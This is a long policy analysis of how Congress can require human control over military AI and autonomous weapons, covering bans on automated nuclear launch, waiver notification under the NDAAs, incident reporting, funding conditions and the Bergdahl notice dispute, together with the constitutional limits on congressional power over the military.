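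**A system retaliates automatically.** The usual example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which Western writers call the "dead hand". Its designers wanted Soviet missiles to launch even if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to act before the missiles would launch. A fully automatic version would launch if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the government.

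The 2026 bans would all cover a system of that kind if it counted as AI. The Senate text is the clearest because it also covers "autonomy", so the department could not avoid the ban by using a simple trigger instead of machine learning. Gillibrand's bill uses the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition is broad enough to cover many older automated systems.

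The department's one remaining argument would be that the president made the decision when he switched the system on. He might have done so days before the launch, without knowing what would trigger it. The same argument weakens section 1638, because switching the system on could be described as the positive human action. Only wording about timing would close this gap.

### A clause that would cover more of the chain

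A drafter could keep the 2023 bill's broad coverage of funds and improve its description of the prohibited system: "None of the funds made available for any fiscal year may be obligated or expended to develop, install or operate a system that can launch a nuclear weapon without a decision by an authorized person at the time of launch and separate actions by at least two other people." This clause does not use the word "autonomous" or depend on a definition of AI. It applies before the system goes into service, when auditors can still examine contracts and test plans. It also leaves open who may authorize a launch, which is a separate and older dispute.

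The clause covers launch but not detonation because a ban on using AI for "detonation", combined with a broad definition of AI, might accidentally cover the fuzes that set off warheads. A fuze works automatically once the missile is on its way, and modern fuzes can adjust the height of the explosion during flight. The Senate and Gillibrand texts could avoid this problem by exempting what a weapon does after an authorized launch.

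Some strategists have argued that the United States may one day need an automatic response, because faster missiles and attacks on communications could leave a president too little time to order one. This is the main military argument against a permanent ban. It is weaker for a country with missile submarines at sea, which an enemy cannot easily destroy in a first strike and which can retaliate hours or days later. Keeping communications with those submarines working would address the same concern without the risk of a machine starting a war by mistake.

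Even if nobody in the government is asking for a system that launches nuclear weapons without human control, Congress has reason to ban one now. The ban would barely restrict the department, and it would be easier to pass before a program has contractors, a budget and supporters. Rules for AI used in warning and advice are harder to write, because AI may bring real benefits there that a flat ban could remove. For those uses, Congress would do better to require independent evidence, realistic tests that include false alarms, and notice before the department connects a new system to the nuclear command network.

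## Notification, reporting and waivers

Congress enacted one reporting requirement in each NDAA for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. The requirements cover changes to Directive 3000.09, approvals of autonomous weapons, and waivers that let a weapon skip the directive's senior review. The department does not have to wait for Congress to reply, and no funding depends on whether it reports on time.

### The three duties in law

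| | FY2024 NDAA, section 251 | FY2025 NDAA, section 1066 | FY2026 NDAA, section 1061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change to Directive 3000.09 | A fixed date each year | A waiver under the directive |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | December 31, from 2025 to 2029 | 30 days after the waiver |
| Form | Briefing | Unclassified report, with a classified annex if needed | Unclassified written notice, with a classified annex if needed |
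| Content | What changed and why | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons approved, waived, under review and not approved | Reasons, the weapon or technology, and the expected duration |
| Recipients | Congressional defense committees | Congressional defense committees | Congressional defense committees |

U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) became law on December 22, 2023. The text that DefenseScoop (2023) quoted calls for "a briefing", but the Congressional Research Service describes the duty more loosely as notifying the committees. Officials can give a briefing orally, leaving staff no written record to compare with the next one. The clause is section 266 in the House-passed bill on the U.S. Congress website.

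U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires the annual report. The department must give dates for its approvals and waivers but not for its refusals. The section's heading refers to "approval and deployment", but none of the report's four lists has to show where weapons are, how many the military has or whether anyone has used them. The Secretary decides how far back the first report goes, since it covers "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary".

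Until December 2025, Congress might not have learned of a waiver signed in January until the end of the year. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* shortened that delay to 30 days. The notification requirement covers any waiver under the directive, while the annual report covers only "lethal" systems. The requirement also has no end date, so if Congress does not extend the annual reports beyond 2029, the committees will still be told about waivers but not about approvals.

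Section 1061 also added legal reviews to three of the annual lists, so the committees should now learn when a weapon is going through a legal review, has failed one or has received permission to skip one. The waiver notice requirement is now section 130g of title 10, but title 10 has another section 130g, according to a footnote in the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*. Citing the NDAA section is therefore safer.

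### From signature to notice

Suppose a drone that hunts missile launchers has not passed its senior review, but the department wants to use it in a war. The Deputy Secretary signs a waiver on day 0, and troops first use the drone on day 3. The department notifies Congress on day 30, the last day the law allows, when the drone has been in use for 27 days. If the waiver was for three weeks, it expired nine days before the notice.

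The notice could also omit the most important events of that month. Section 1061 requires the notice to include only the reasons, a description and the expected duration, so if the drone hit a bus on day 5, the department would not have to mention it.

If the law required 15 days' advance notice, the drafter would have to specify whether the notice must come before the waiver or before the drone's first use. Suppose troops need three days to get ready after the department signs the waiver. If notice must come 15 days before first use, the department can send the notice and sign the waiver on day 0, and troops can use the drone on day 15. If notice must come 15 days before the waiver, the department sends the notice on day 0 and signs on day 15, so troops can use the drone on day 18.

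| Notice rule | The committees learn | Troops can first use the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Current law, at the deadline | Day 30 | Day 3 |
| Within 48 hours after the waiver | Day 2 | Day 3 |
| 15 days before first use | Day 0 | Day 15 |
| 15 days before the waiver | Day 0 | Day 18 |

During those 15 days, the committees could ask for the test results, question the officials who wanted the waiver and object in writing, but they could not veto the drone. The department might then narrow the area where the drone may operate or add an operator who can stop it. The drawback is a delay of 12 or 15 days, which may not matter for a weapon the department has planned for months but could matter a great deal in a battle.

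A 48-hour rule works surprisingly well in this example. The committees would learn of the decision one day before the drone's first use, without delaying the troops. The committees would have little chance to change the decision, but they could ask about the drone while it was in use instead of four weeks later.

### How fast Congress hears about other operations

Forty-eight hours is already the usual notice period for some other military activities. The U.S. Code (2023) requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military operation", broadly, one to kill or capture people outside a declared theater of active armed conflict. A similar section covers sensitive cyber operations. The U.S. Code's *Notification Requirements for Cyber Weapons* also requires the Secretary to report the use of an approved cyber weapon within 48 hours and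 to send the committees the combined results of legal reviews every quarter.

| Event | Law | Notice to the defense committees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive military operation | 10 U.S.C. 130f | Within 48 hours after it |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | 10 U.S.C. 395 | Within 48 hours after it |
| Use of a cyber weapon | 10 U.S.C. 396 | Within 48 hours after it |
| Waiver for an autonomous weapon | FY2026 NDAA, section 1061 | Within 30 days after it |
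| First use of an autonomous weapon | No specific rule | None |

The department therefore has 15 times as long to report a waiver as to report the use of a cyber weapon. The reporting period under the laws on operations starts when the military acts, while the period under section 1061 starts when an official signs a waiver. If a drone passed its review and so never received a waiver, no law would require a notice when troops first used it.

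The laws can overlap. If troops used the hypothetical drone to kill someone outside a declared war zone on day 3, the committees should hear of the operation by day 5. But the department might not explain in that notice that the drone chose its own target or had skipped a review. Committee staff would have to connect it with the waiver notice, which would arrive 25 days later. In a declared theater of war, where the military is most likely to need a new weapon urgently, the committees might not receive a notice about the operation at all.

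### Urgent operations

A unit under drone attack every night cannot easily wait 15 days for a weapon that might protect it. On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days after the reviewers have the information they need, so a 15-day notice period would be longer than the review.

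The argument for speed applies more to weapons that attack than to counter-drone weapons. Many counter-drone weapons defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming machines, so they may be exempt from the senior review and not need a waiver. A better example is a drone that can still hunt launchers when the enemy jams its radio link.

Secrecy is another reason to give notice later. If word of a new weapon leaks before its first use, the enemy can hide launchers or prepare decoys. The committees already receive classified information about operations, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. The department could reduce that risk by telling only the committees' leaders at first, as long as the law set a date for telling the other members.

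An advance-notice rule could also lead a program office to try harder to classify its weapon as exempt from the review, to avoid the 15 days. An exempt weapon would need no waiver, so Congress would receive no notice at any time.

Drafters often add an emergency exception to a waiting period, but one would not work for waivers under the directive. The directive allows a waiver only for "urgent military need", so the department would already have claimed urgency in every case and could always use the exception to skip the wait. Foreign arms sales have an exception of this kind. Congress normally receives 30 days' notice of large sales, or 15 for NATO members and some other allies, but the president can skip the wait by declaring an emergency, and administrations of both parties have done so.

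A better compromise would be to require a short notice within 48 hours of every waiver and a full explanation within 30 days. The waiver could expire after, say, 180 days unless the department renewed it and sent a new notice. A one-page notice takes an afternoon to write, so a commander would have little reason to blame the requirement for losing a battle. Congress could still require notice before the first deployment of a weapon that the department plans to buy in large numbers, because there is time to give it.

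### How a notice can comply and reveal little

Section 1061 requires the notice to be unclassified, but it lets the Secretary put whatever he considers necessary in a classified annex. The unclassified part might describe the weapon as "an uncrewed aerial system" and give the reason as "urgent military need". Committee members could read the annex, but they could not discuss it in public or use it to persuade colleagues who had not seen it.

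None of the three notification laws requires the department to publish anything, so even an unclassified notice may not be public. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, for example, is unclassified, but the only edition open to the public dates from 2018, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

A larger gap is that the annual report omits weapons exempt from review. It lists only weapons that the department approved, refused, waived or is still reviewing. If a service wrongly decides that its drone is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt, the drone will not appear in the report, and Congress cannot see the mistake because it has no list of exempt weapons to check.

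Congress could easily close this gap by asking for a fifth list that gives the reason for each exemption, since officials already have to document exemptions. The working group that advises on the reviews could compile the list because, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), its members include representatives of the general counsel and the testing director.

The annual report also depends on a term that Congress did not define. Section 1066 covers "lethal autonomous weapon systems", but the directive defines only "autonomous weapon system". The department might leave out a drone built to destroy radars, on the theory that it targets equipment, even though it could kill the radar's crew. According to the summary of Tan's July article, "no one can agree" on what autonomous weapons are, so the department is left to decide for itself what the reporting duty covers.

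Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the department to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few operators. A new autonomous weapon with 40 trained operators would fall well below the threshold.

The department could also replace the directive. The waiver notice in section 1061 extends to "any successor directive", and the annual report in section 1066 to "any successor document". The department also issues rules as instructions, manuals and memoranda. If it moved the review into an instruction, the annual report would still cover it, but a lawyer could argue that the waiver notice did not. The part of section 251 that DefenseScoop quoted names only Directive 3000.09. Cancelling that directive and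 issuing a new document under another number would presumably count as a "modification", but including the word "successor" would have removed the doubt.

Section 251 does not require a briefing when the department changes a document other than the directive. It did not require one for the revised targeting doctrine, for example, even though that doctrine covers much the same subject as the directive.

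Section 1061 may also not cover every decision to set the directive aside. It applies to a waiver "under" Directive 3000.09, meaning one that the directive itself allows. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements under separate authority. If the board waived the senior review to speed up an AI weapon, the department could claim that section 1061 did not apply because the waiver was not made under the directive.

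Interim approvals raise a similar problem. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum lets officials approve systems temporarily when tests indicate low or manageable risk. If the department did the same in its senior reviews, it could call the result an approval rather than a waiver. The weapon would then appear in the annual report, possibly a year later, but not in a waiver notice.

Long waivers can also be missing from annual reports while they are still in force. The department has to state only a waiver's "anticipated" duration and need not report an extension. Each annual report after the first covers the period since the previous one, so a three-year waiver signed in March 2026 should appear in the report due that December but may be missing from the next two. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update whenever the department extends a waiver, and regular updates on waivers with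 no end date.

A drafter could close several of these gaps by tying the notice requirement to the decision instead of the document: "The Secretary shall notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours of any decision, under any authority, to develop or field an autonomous weapon system without a review that Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as in effect on January 25, 2023, would have required." This wording would cover the board, an interim approval that left out part of the review, and a weaker replacement for the directive. Congress would still not learn of a weapon that officials had wrongly judged exempt, so it would need the fifth list as well.

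### What is publicly known

The department said little about its reviews even before these laws took effect. DefenseScoop reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon had not confirmed whether any weapon had gone through the process since it revised the directive that January. A year later, DefenseScoop (2024) described officials as still "tight-lipped" about specific weapons and the results of their reviews.

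The first annual report was due on December 31, 2025. As of early December 2026, neither that report nor any waiver notice appears to be public. The department may still have complied with the law, since it may have sent the report to the committees, which do not have to release it, and may have granted no waivers. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still listed waivers as a subject of possible future disclosures.

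The committees may also have received a briefing on a new version of the directive. If Hegseth met the president's deadline, that briefing was due by about October 3.

The committees can use the second annual report, due on December 31, 2026, to check whether the department gave notice of its waivers on time. The report should list every lethal autonomous weapon that received a waiver during the year, and the department should already have sent a separate notice for each waiver. If a listed weapon had no notice, the department would have missed the 30-day deadline, unless it signed the waiver in December.

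Congress has also learned about military AI from GAO rather than from the department's own reports. In GAO's October survey of ten AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, according to KJZZ. None of the three notification laws would have required the department to tell Congress about those risks. GAO published its findings, whereas the annual reports go only to the committees. A member who suspects that those reports are incomplete could ask GAO to compare them with the department's review files.

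Members of Congress can also request information directly. The FY2026 NDAA required the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026, but not to announce that it had done so. In March, Senator Jim Banks requested a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues found that, as of the end of June, no public information showed whether the committee existed. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and the report must include a strategy with safeguards to maintain appropriate human decision-making.

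### Waivers and notice in the 2026 bills

The bills that would turn the directive's standards into law also need to specify whether anyone can waive them. The Senate committee's section 1647 sets out a review process but does not address the directive's waiver, so Basumallik and colleagues consider it unclear whether the waiver would survive. An internal policy cannot normally excuse the department from a statute, which suggests that the Deputy Secretary could not waive the new review.

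However, the department might not need his signature. Officials could treat the section's closing rule, which protects rapid deployment in a crisis or war, as permission to skip the review. The rule would then work like a waiver, but without a written reason, an end date or a notice to Congress. It would be better to allow waivers openly and apply section 1061's notice requirement to them.

The House committee's version would give the department a year after enactment to update its policy, compared with the 90 days in the president's June memorandum. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the department could wait until the end of December 2027 to issue the update and until late January 2028 to brief the committees. By then the autonomous warfare command that the Pentagon plans for October 2027 would have been operating for about three months.

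Slotkin's bill would allow its ban on lethal force to be waived. Unlike the present waiver, this one could allow lethal force without the human judgment that the directive requires. It would also need its own notice clause, because section 1061 covers only waivers under the directive. Gillibrand's bill is closest to the 15-day example because it would require notice to the Armed Services committees 15 days before the first deployment of a high-consequence use of AI.

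Schiff's HALO Act has no waiver clause and relies on deadlines and reports. It would take effect 180 days after enactment. The Secretary would then have another 180 days to review every covered system in use and attest to Congress whether each complies with the rules on design, testing and prohibited uses. If he could not attest that a system complied, he would have to "immediately cease all use" of it.

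The bill weakens its own rule that the department must immediately stop using a system that does not comply. It calls for the plan for fixing such a system to include any "operational or national security justification" for "continued use of the system pending remediation", which would be unnecessary if the department had to stop immediately. Another section requires a report every six months on fielded systems that do not comply, with a legal justification for keeping each one. A department lawyer could read the two passages together as an unwritten waiver. If Schiff wants to allow exceptions, the bill should state who may grant them and for how long. Otherwise, he should delete the references to continued use.

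The dates also need revising, because the first six-monthly report would be due six months after enactment, about when the act takes effect and six months before the Secretary must finish his review. Unless the department started early, it would have almost nothing to report.

The HALO Act would send its reports to the Armed Services, Intelligence and Judiciary committees but not to Appropriations, which would write any funding ban that followed from an unfavorable report. A short amendment could add the Appropriations committees to the list.

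Schiff's bill is stricter than any of the enacted duties in one respect, because it would require the department to publish changes to its AI ethics principles and responsible AI strategy at least 30 days before they took effect. Section 251 allows the department to brief the committees in private 30 days after it has changed the directive. Congress could apply the same rule as Schiff's bill to the directive, since it contains no secret technical data and the department has published it before.

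### Reporting accidents

Notices about waivers and approvals cannot show whether a weapon works as expected once troops have it. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House and Senate committees' NDAA bills both include provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. This reporting can help engineers find a fault that has appeared in several units, but it benefits Congress only if the department must also pass serious cases on to it.

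The HALO Act would have the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation keep a central repository of incidents, weapon failures and unintended behavior. The bill's exception for missile defenses and similar systems does not mention the section on testing, so the repository should also include failures of those weapons. But the bill does not say who must report to the repository, how soon, or whether congressional staff may search it.

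The bill would require reports to Congress every six months on significant operational uses of AI, including "a detailed accounting of any critical incidents". If a report went out on January 1 and a drone hit an ambulance on January 10, the committees might not hear of it officially until July 1. Each report covers the preceding year, so the incident would also appear in the following January's report.

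The bill does not define a critical incident, but gives as examples civilian deaths and injuries, damage to civilian objects, and effects inconsistent with the law of armed conflict. A drone's mistaken attack on American troops might not fit any of these. An incident in which a drone selected a school bus as a target and stopped only because its operator noticed would not fit either, although engineers could learn nearly as much from it as from a strike. Both kinds of incident should go into the repository, and Congress should receive at least a count of the near misses.

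Troops and contractors may be the first to know about a fault. The HALO Act would let them report concerns anonymously, but the confidentiality it offers "shall not extend to significant misconduct, including violations of law". The drafters may have meant that people cannot hide their own misconduct by reporting it. Read literally, the clause could also deny confidentiality to those who most need it, such as someone reporting that a weapon was used illegally.

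Congress could borrow the 48-hour deadline from the rules on operations. The department would have to send Congress a brief notice within 48 hours of learning that an autonomous weapon had killed or injured someone it was not meant to attack, had kept attacking after an order to stop, or had left its permitted area. It would also have to preserve the weapon's logs and software version, and the testing director would send a fuller account within 60 days. The Senate's NDAA already has a section on notifying failures at military hospitals that affect patient care, so the committee is familiar with the idea. A sponsor could also have the bill withhold travel money, as it does elsewhere, until an overdue incident report arrives.

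## What happens when the executive does not comply

The Defense Department could miss every notice deadline in section 1061 without misspending any money, because no funding depends on those notices. If Congress makes funding depend on a notice, certification or report, officials who spend it without meeting that condition may violate the Antideficiency Act, which carries criminal penalties. But Congress cannot impose those penalties itself, and it has more often responded to defiance by withholding something else, most recently the defense secretary's travel money.

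### When spending becomes unlawful

The purpose statute, which dates from 1809, provides that appropriations "shall be applied only to the objects for which the appropriations were made". To decide whether an account can pay for something, GAO asks whether the expense serves the account's purpose, whether any law forbids it, and whether Congress has provided for it more specifically elsewhere. Research money, for example, normally cannot buy drones for troops.

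Paying for something from an account meant for another purpose is often easy to fix. If the department charged the drones to the wrong account but had enough money in the right one, it can correct its books. If no account could lawfully pay, it has a problem under the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend or commit more than an appropriation makes available, or to commit money before Congress has provided it. Congress passed the first version in 1870, when departments often used up a year's money early and then asked for more.

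GAO applies the Antideficiency Act to spending on prohibited purposes as well as to spending above a total. If Congress provides that none of the money may be used for an activity, the amount available for that activity is zero, so any spending on it exceeds that amount.

An official who violates the act can be suspended without pay or dismissed. A knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison, but nobody is publicly known to have been convicted. The agency head must also report each violation to the president and Congress. In practice, the act matters most to the budget officers and program managers who approve commitments. A Secretary cannot spend much without them, and each has a personal reason to ask for written legal advice before approving anything.

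Whether the Antideficiency Act covers a funding ban can depend on which law contains the ban. GAO applies the act to bans in any statute, but the Justice Department has read it more narrowly when the ban is outside the appropriation itself. A sponsor who wins a funding limit in the NDAA should ask appropriators to repeat it in their bill, as Congress did with limits on transfers from Guantánamo Bay.

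### Five detainees and a missing notice

On May 31, 2014, the department sent five Taliban detainees from Guantánamo to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier whom the Taliban had held since 2009. Section 1035 of the FY2014 NDAA allowed such transfers if the Secretary made certain findings and notified eight committees at least 30 days ahead. Section 8111 of that year's defense appropriations act barred the use of its funds for any transfer "except in accordance with section 1035".

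Notice was due by May 1. The Secretary's letters were dated May 31, and Senate staff told GAO that committee leaders received phone calls that day and the next, and the letters on June 2. Nine Republican senators asked for a legal opinion, which GAO issued on August 21, 12 weeks after the transfer. The reasoning in GAO's *Department of Defense--Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014) has four steps:

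1. Section 8111 let the department spend the act's money on a transfer only if it followed section 1035.
2. Section 1035 required 30 days' notice, and the department gave none before the transfer.
3. The amount legally available for the transfer was therefore zero.
4. The department committed $988,400 from the Army's operation and maintenance account, so it exceeded the available amount by $988,400.

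The department supplied that figure, and GAO described it as a minimum. The figure covered what the department had charged to the account for the transfer, so a more serious breach of the law could have produced a smaller one.

GAO had reasoned the same way in 2010 about the Secret Service. A law required the agency to give congressional committees 15 days' notice before shifting more than $5 million within its budget, but it committed $5.1 million before giving notice. Congress might not have objected to this use of the money, but the money was not available until the agency had told the committees.

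The Pentagon argued that section 8111 blocked only transfers that were unlawful under section 1035, and that the Secretary's findings made this transfer lawful whether or not he gave notice. GAO responded that section 8111 did not rank the parts of section 1035, and that the Pentagon's reading would make the notice requirement meaningless. A drafter could prevent this dispute by writing "unless the Secretary has complied with every requirement of section 1035, including notice".

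The department also cited a 1976 GAO opinion that found that bans on paying for "combat activity" in South Vietnam and Cambodia did not prevent the rescue of Americans there. GAO distinguished that opinion because it concerned what counted as combat, while the 2014 question was whether the department had given notice. Finally, the department claimed that section 8111 was unconstitutional as applied to the exchange, because waiting would have interfered with the president's duty to protect Americans abroad. GAO declined to rule on that claim.

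Congress could attach a similar funding condition to autonomous-weapon waivers: "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to field an autonomous weapon system under a waiver except in accordance with section 1061." Suppose a drone unit costs $200,000 a day and the department sends its notice at the end of day 50. Section 1061 allows 30 days, so spending through day 30 would be lawful, but the $4 million spent over the next 20 days would violate the condition. If the law instead required notice before the drone's first use, all spending on that use before the notice would be unlawful.

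### What the ruling changed

UPI (2014) reported that Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, had argued that delay would have meant losing Bergdahl, and that the administration had briefed Congress earlier about a possible exchange. Senator Thad Cochran objected that a president cannot ignore laws "that he himself has signed". Roll Call's *GAO: Pentagon Broke Law in Bergdahl Case* (2014) noted that most Republicans and "more than a few Democrats" already thought the administration had flouted the notice requirement.

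After the ruling, a Pentagon spokesman repeated Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel's testimony that the recovery was lawful and said the Justice Department agreed, according to the Miami Herald. That agreement made a prosecution very unlikely, since the Justice Department would have had to charge officials for something its own lawyers considered legal. GAO could not prosecute them itself, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that GAO's head, whom Congress can remove, may not exercise executive power. The Daily Signal, then the Heritage Foundation's news outlet, concluded that the ruling would cause embarrassment but lead to no trial or remedy.

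The House voted 249 to 163 that September to condemn the failure to give notice. No official was prosecuted. But the 30-day rule remained in force, and the administration gave notice of later transfers. This suggests that the episode made a second breach politically riskier, even though the first brought no legal penalty.

### The constitutional dispute

The Pentagon claims that the president could disregard section 8111, but courts have never fully settled the argument behind that claim. Defenders of Congress start with its Article I powers to appropriate money and to make rules for the armed forces. They reason that if Congress can refuse to fund a drone, it can also fund one on the condition that a person approves each target.

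Congress can refuse to provide money, but it cannot attach a condition that the Constitution forbids. In 1943 it cut off the salaries of three officials whom a House committee had accused of subversion, and in 1946 the Supreme Court struck down the cutoff as punishment without a trial. The validity of a condition on autonomous weapons therefore depends on whether it takes over a decision that belongs to the president.

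The president's lawyers argue that his role as commander in chief includes deciding how to fight. They often quote Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote in 1866 that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". They also argue that Congress cannot use money to impose a rule it could not impose directly. The Pentagon argued this in 2014, when it said section 8111 imposed "through the spending power the same unconstitutional requirement" as the notice rule.

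It is hard to dispute that Congress cannot order a general to attack a particular hill. The president would have more trouble showing that "conduct of campaigns" also covers notices, weapon designs and general rules for using force, because Congress has long regulated discipline, the treatment of prisoners and the punishment of war crimes, all of which affect how soldiers fight.

Even if a court found a condition unconstitutional, the president would still need an appropriation. Finding one was easy in the Bergdahl case, because the Army's operating account can pay for many things once nobody enforces the ban. It would be harder if Congress had provided $1 billion for a drone program solely on the condition that the drones have a human approval mode. A court that struck down the condition would have to decide whether Congress would have provided the money without it. If not, the appropriation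 might be invalid too.

### Youngstown and what scholars make of it

Lawyers on both sides start with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. In that last situation, the president wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress may not limit.

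A Secretary who defied a funding ban by fielding a drone would be in the weakest of those positions. Jackson also wrote that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command", which especially supports limits on buying equipment.

Other decisions offer support to both sides. In 1804 the Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship sailing from a French port, because Congress had allowed seizures only of ships sailing to one. The captain had followed the president's instructions, but the statute prevailed, even during naval hostilities. In 2015 the Court upheld a president's refusal to follow a law on how passports should describe Jerusalem, because the power to recognize foreign governments belongs to the president alone. A president can therefore win even when defying a statute, the position Jackson considered weakest, but that case concerned diplomacy, not the equipment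 or rules of the armed forces.

David Barron and Martin Lederman made the fullest historical case for Congress in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008). They found that Congress regulated the conduct of war in detail and that presidents rarely claimed a right to ignore such statutes before the mid-twentieth century. John Yoo takes a much broader view of the president's war powers in *The Continuation of Politics by Other Means* (1996), but he treats funding as Congress's main check on them. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon than about whether it can regulate the weapon's use. Zachary Price's *Funding Restrictions and Separation of Powers* (2018) takes a middle position, arguing that Congress has nearly complete control over resources but may not use that control to dictate how the president exercises powers that do not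 depend on those resources.

Presidents often announce their objections in advance, in signing statements. Obama wrote in December 2013, five months before the transfer to Qatar, that section 1035 would violate the separation of powers "in certain circumstances". President Trump's statement on the FY2019 NDAA listed dozens of provisions he considered constitutionally doubtful. A signing statement does not change the law, and a president who wants to reject one section has to veto the whole bill. But agency lawyers can learn from the statement which arguments the White House will support. If a future statement objected to a human-judgment requirement, the committees would have good reason to ask immediately how the department planned to comply.

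### Buying a weapon and using it in battle

A limit on buying a weapon is much easier to defend than a limit on using it. The constitutional risk rises as a condition gets closer to a particular military decision.

| Limit | Basis for Congress | The president's best objection |
|---|---|---|
| No money to buy the drone | Control of appropriations and of military equipment | Almost none |
| No fielding before realistic tests | The same, plus rules for the armed forces | Troops may need the drone before the tests finish |
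| No drone that operators cannot stop | The same | It removes a useful design from a commander's choices |
| No lethal force without human judgment | General rules for the armed forces | It limits decisions during combat |
| No use of the drone in a named battle | Control of appropriations | It directs a campaign |

Congress has gone as far as restricting the use of forces and weapons. In 1973 it barred funds for American combat in Indochina after August 15, and President Nixon ended the bombing of Cambodia on that date. In 1996 it enacted a one-year moratorium on most uses of antipersonnel landmines, to begin three years later. Military leaders objected, and Congress let the president waive the moratorium before it began, so no president had to defy it. Neither episode led to a court ruling on how far Congress may go. The landmine law is the closer comparison for autonomous weapons because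 it restricted a type of weapon in every war.

An exception for self-defense, like the one in the Democrats' proposed limit on operations against Iran, removes the most sympathetic argument against a limit on use. A similar exception for autonomous weapons would have to be narrow, because commanders can describe many attacks as defensive, including a search for missile launchers that have not fired.

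The safer way for Congress to require human judgment is to put most of the requirement into conditions on what the department may buy and field. Congress could refuse to fund drones that lack a way to stop an attack, a record of the operator's decisions or a setting that requires approval. The president would have trouble claiming a constitutional right to equipment that Congress never paid for. But an operator could switch off the approval setting in battle, so a purchase condition cannot replace a rule on use. Congress would need both, and should write them so that a court could strike down the rule on use without affecting the purchase condition.

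### Moving money around a condition

An administration that does not want to challenge a condition openly can look for money that the condition does not cover. The Defense Department may usually shift money within an account, which budget officials call reprogramming. Moving money between accounts requires authority from a statute. The annual defense appropriations act provides some, but only for higher-priority military needs that the department did not foresee, and never for an item that Congress has denied.

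The wall on the Mexican border tested those limits. Trump asked for $5.7 billion in the budget for fiscal year 2019, and Congress provided $1.375 billion after a 35-day shutdown. On February 15, 2019, the day he signed that law, Trump declared a national emergency and announced that he would use other money:

- about $600 million from a Treasury fund of seized assets
- up to $2.5 billion through the Pentagon's counter-drug program
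- up to $3.6 billion from military construction projects

With the money from Congress, that came to about $8.1 billion. The counter-drug account did not have $2.5 billion to spare, so the Pentagon first transferred money into it, including $1 billion from Army personnel accounts. Adam Smith, who then chaired the House Armed Services Committee, refused to approve the $1 billion transfer. The Pentagon made it anyway, which was legal after *Chadha* but broke with long-standing practice.

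The legal dispute was over whether Congress had "denied" money for the wall. GAO found the counter-drug transfers lawful because Congress had refused money for the Department of Homeland Security, not for the Pentagon's account. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that Congress had denied money for the wall, whichever department asked for it. By then the Supreme Court had let construction continue during the lawsuit, saying that the plaintiffs probably had no right to enforce the transfer limits. Congress also voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

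The same ambiguity could arise with drones. If Congress refused money for a "Falcon" swarm in the Navy's budget, the Army might request a transfer for similar drones under another name. A sponsor could remove the ambiguity by describing the weapon and barring the use of any transfer or reprogramming authority to fund it.

The department strayed further from an account's usual purpose during the shutdown of October 2025, when Trump ordered it to keep paying troops and it used about $8 billion in research money to do so. Critics saw a violation of the purpose statute, because payroll is not research, and of the Antideficiency Act, because Congress had provided no new personnel money. But few members of Congress wanted to demand that soldiers go without pay. An administration is most likely to succeed with legally doubtful spending when the purpose is popular, as protecting troops with a drone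 would be.

A condition can also leave other agencies uncovered. If it applies only to the Secretary of Defense or to Pentagon funds, the Central Intelligence Agency could still operate an armed autonomous drone with its own money. To cover the whole government, Congress would have to write the condition to apply to every agency, which would also require support from the Intelligence committees.

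### Secret programs and late reports

Funding conditions apply to classified programs too, but fewer people can check compliance. Before the Pentagon starts a special access program, which has tighter secrecy than ordinary classified work, it must notify the defense committees and wait 30 days. For the most sensitive programs, the Secretary of Defense can then share information with only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. If an autonomous weapon program were handled this way, only those eight members of Congress might be able to notice a breach, often with little help from staff.

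Those eight could still restrict the program through an appropriations act's classified annex, which is binding if the act incorporates it. Their main difficulty would be persuading colleagues who did not know what they were voting on. If a public rule covered all autonomous weapons, including classified ones, they would not have to persuade those colleagues separately for each program.

Lateness is a much more common form of noncompliance, and even a hold on funds may not make the department submit an overdue report. If the department can manage until September 30 on the money it has, and the next year's act does not repeat the hold, the department can spend the new funds without ever submitting the report. A drafter can prevent this by applying the hold to "this or any subsequent fiscal year" until the report arrives.

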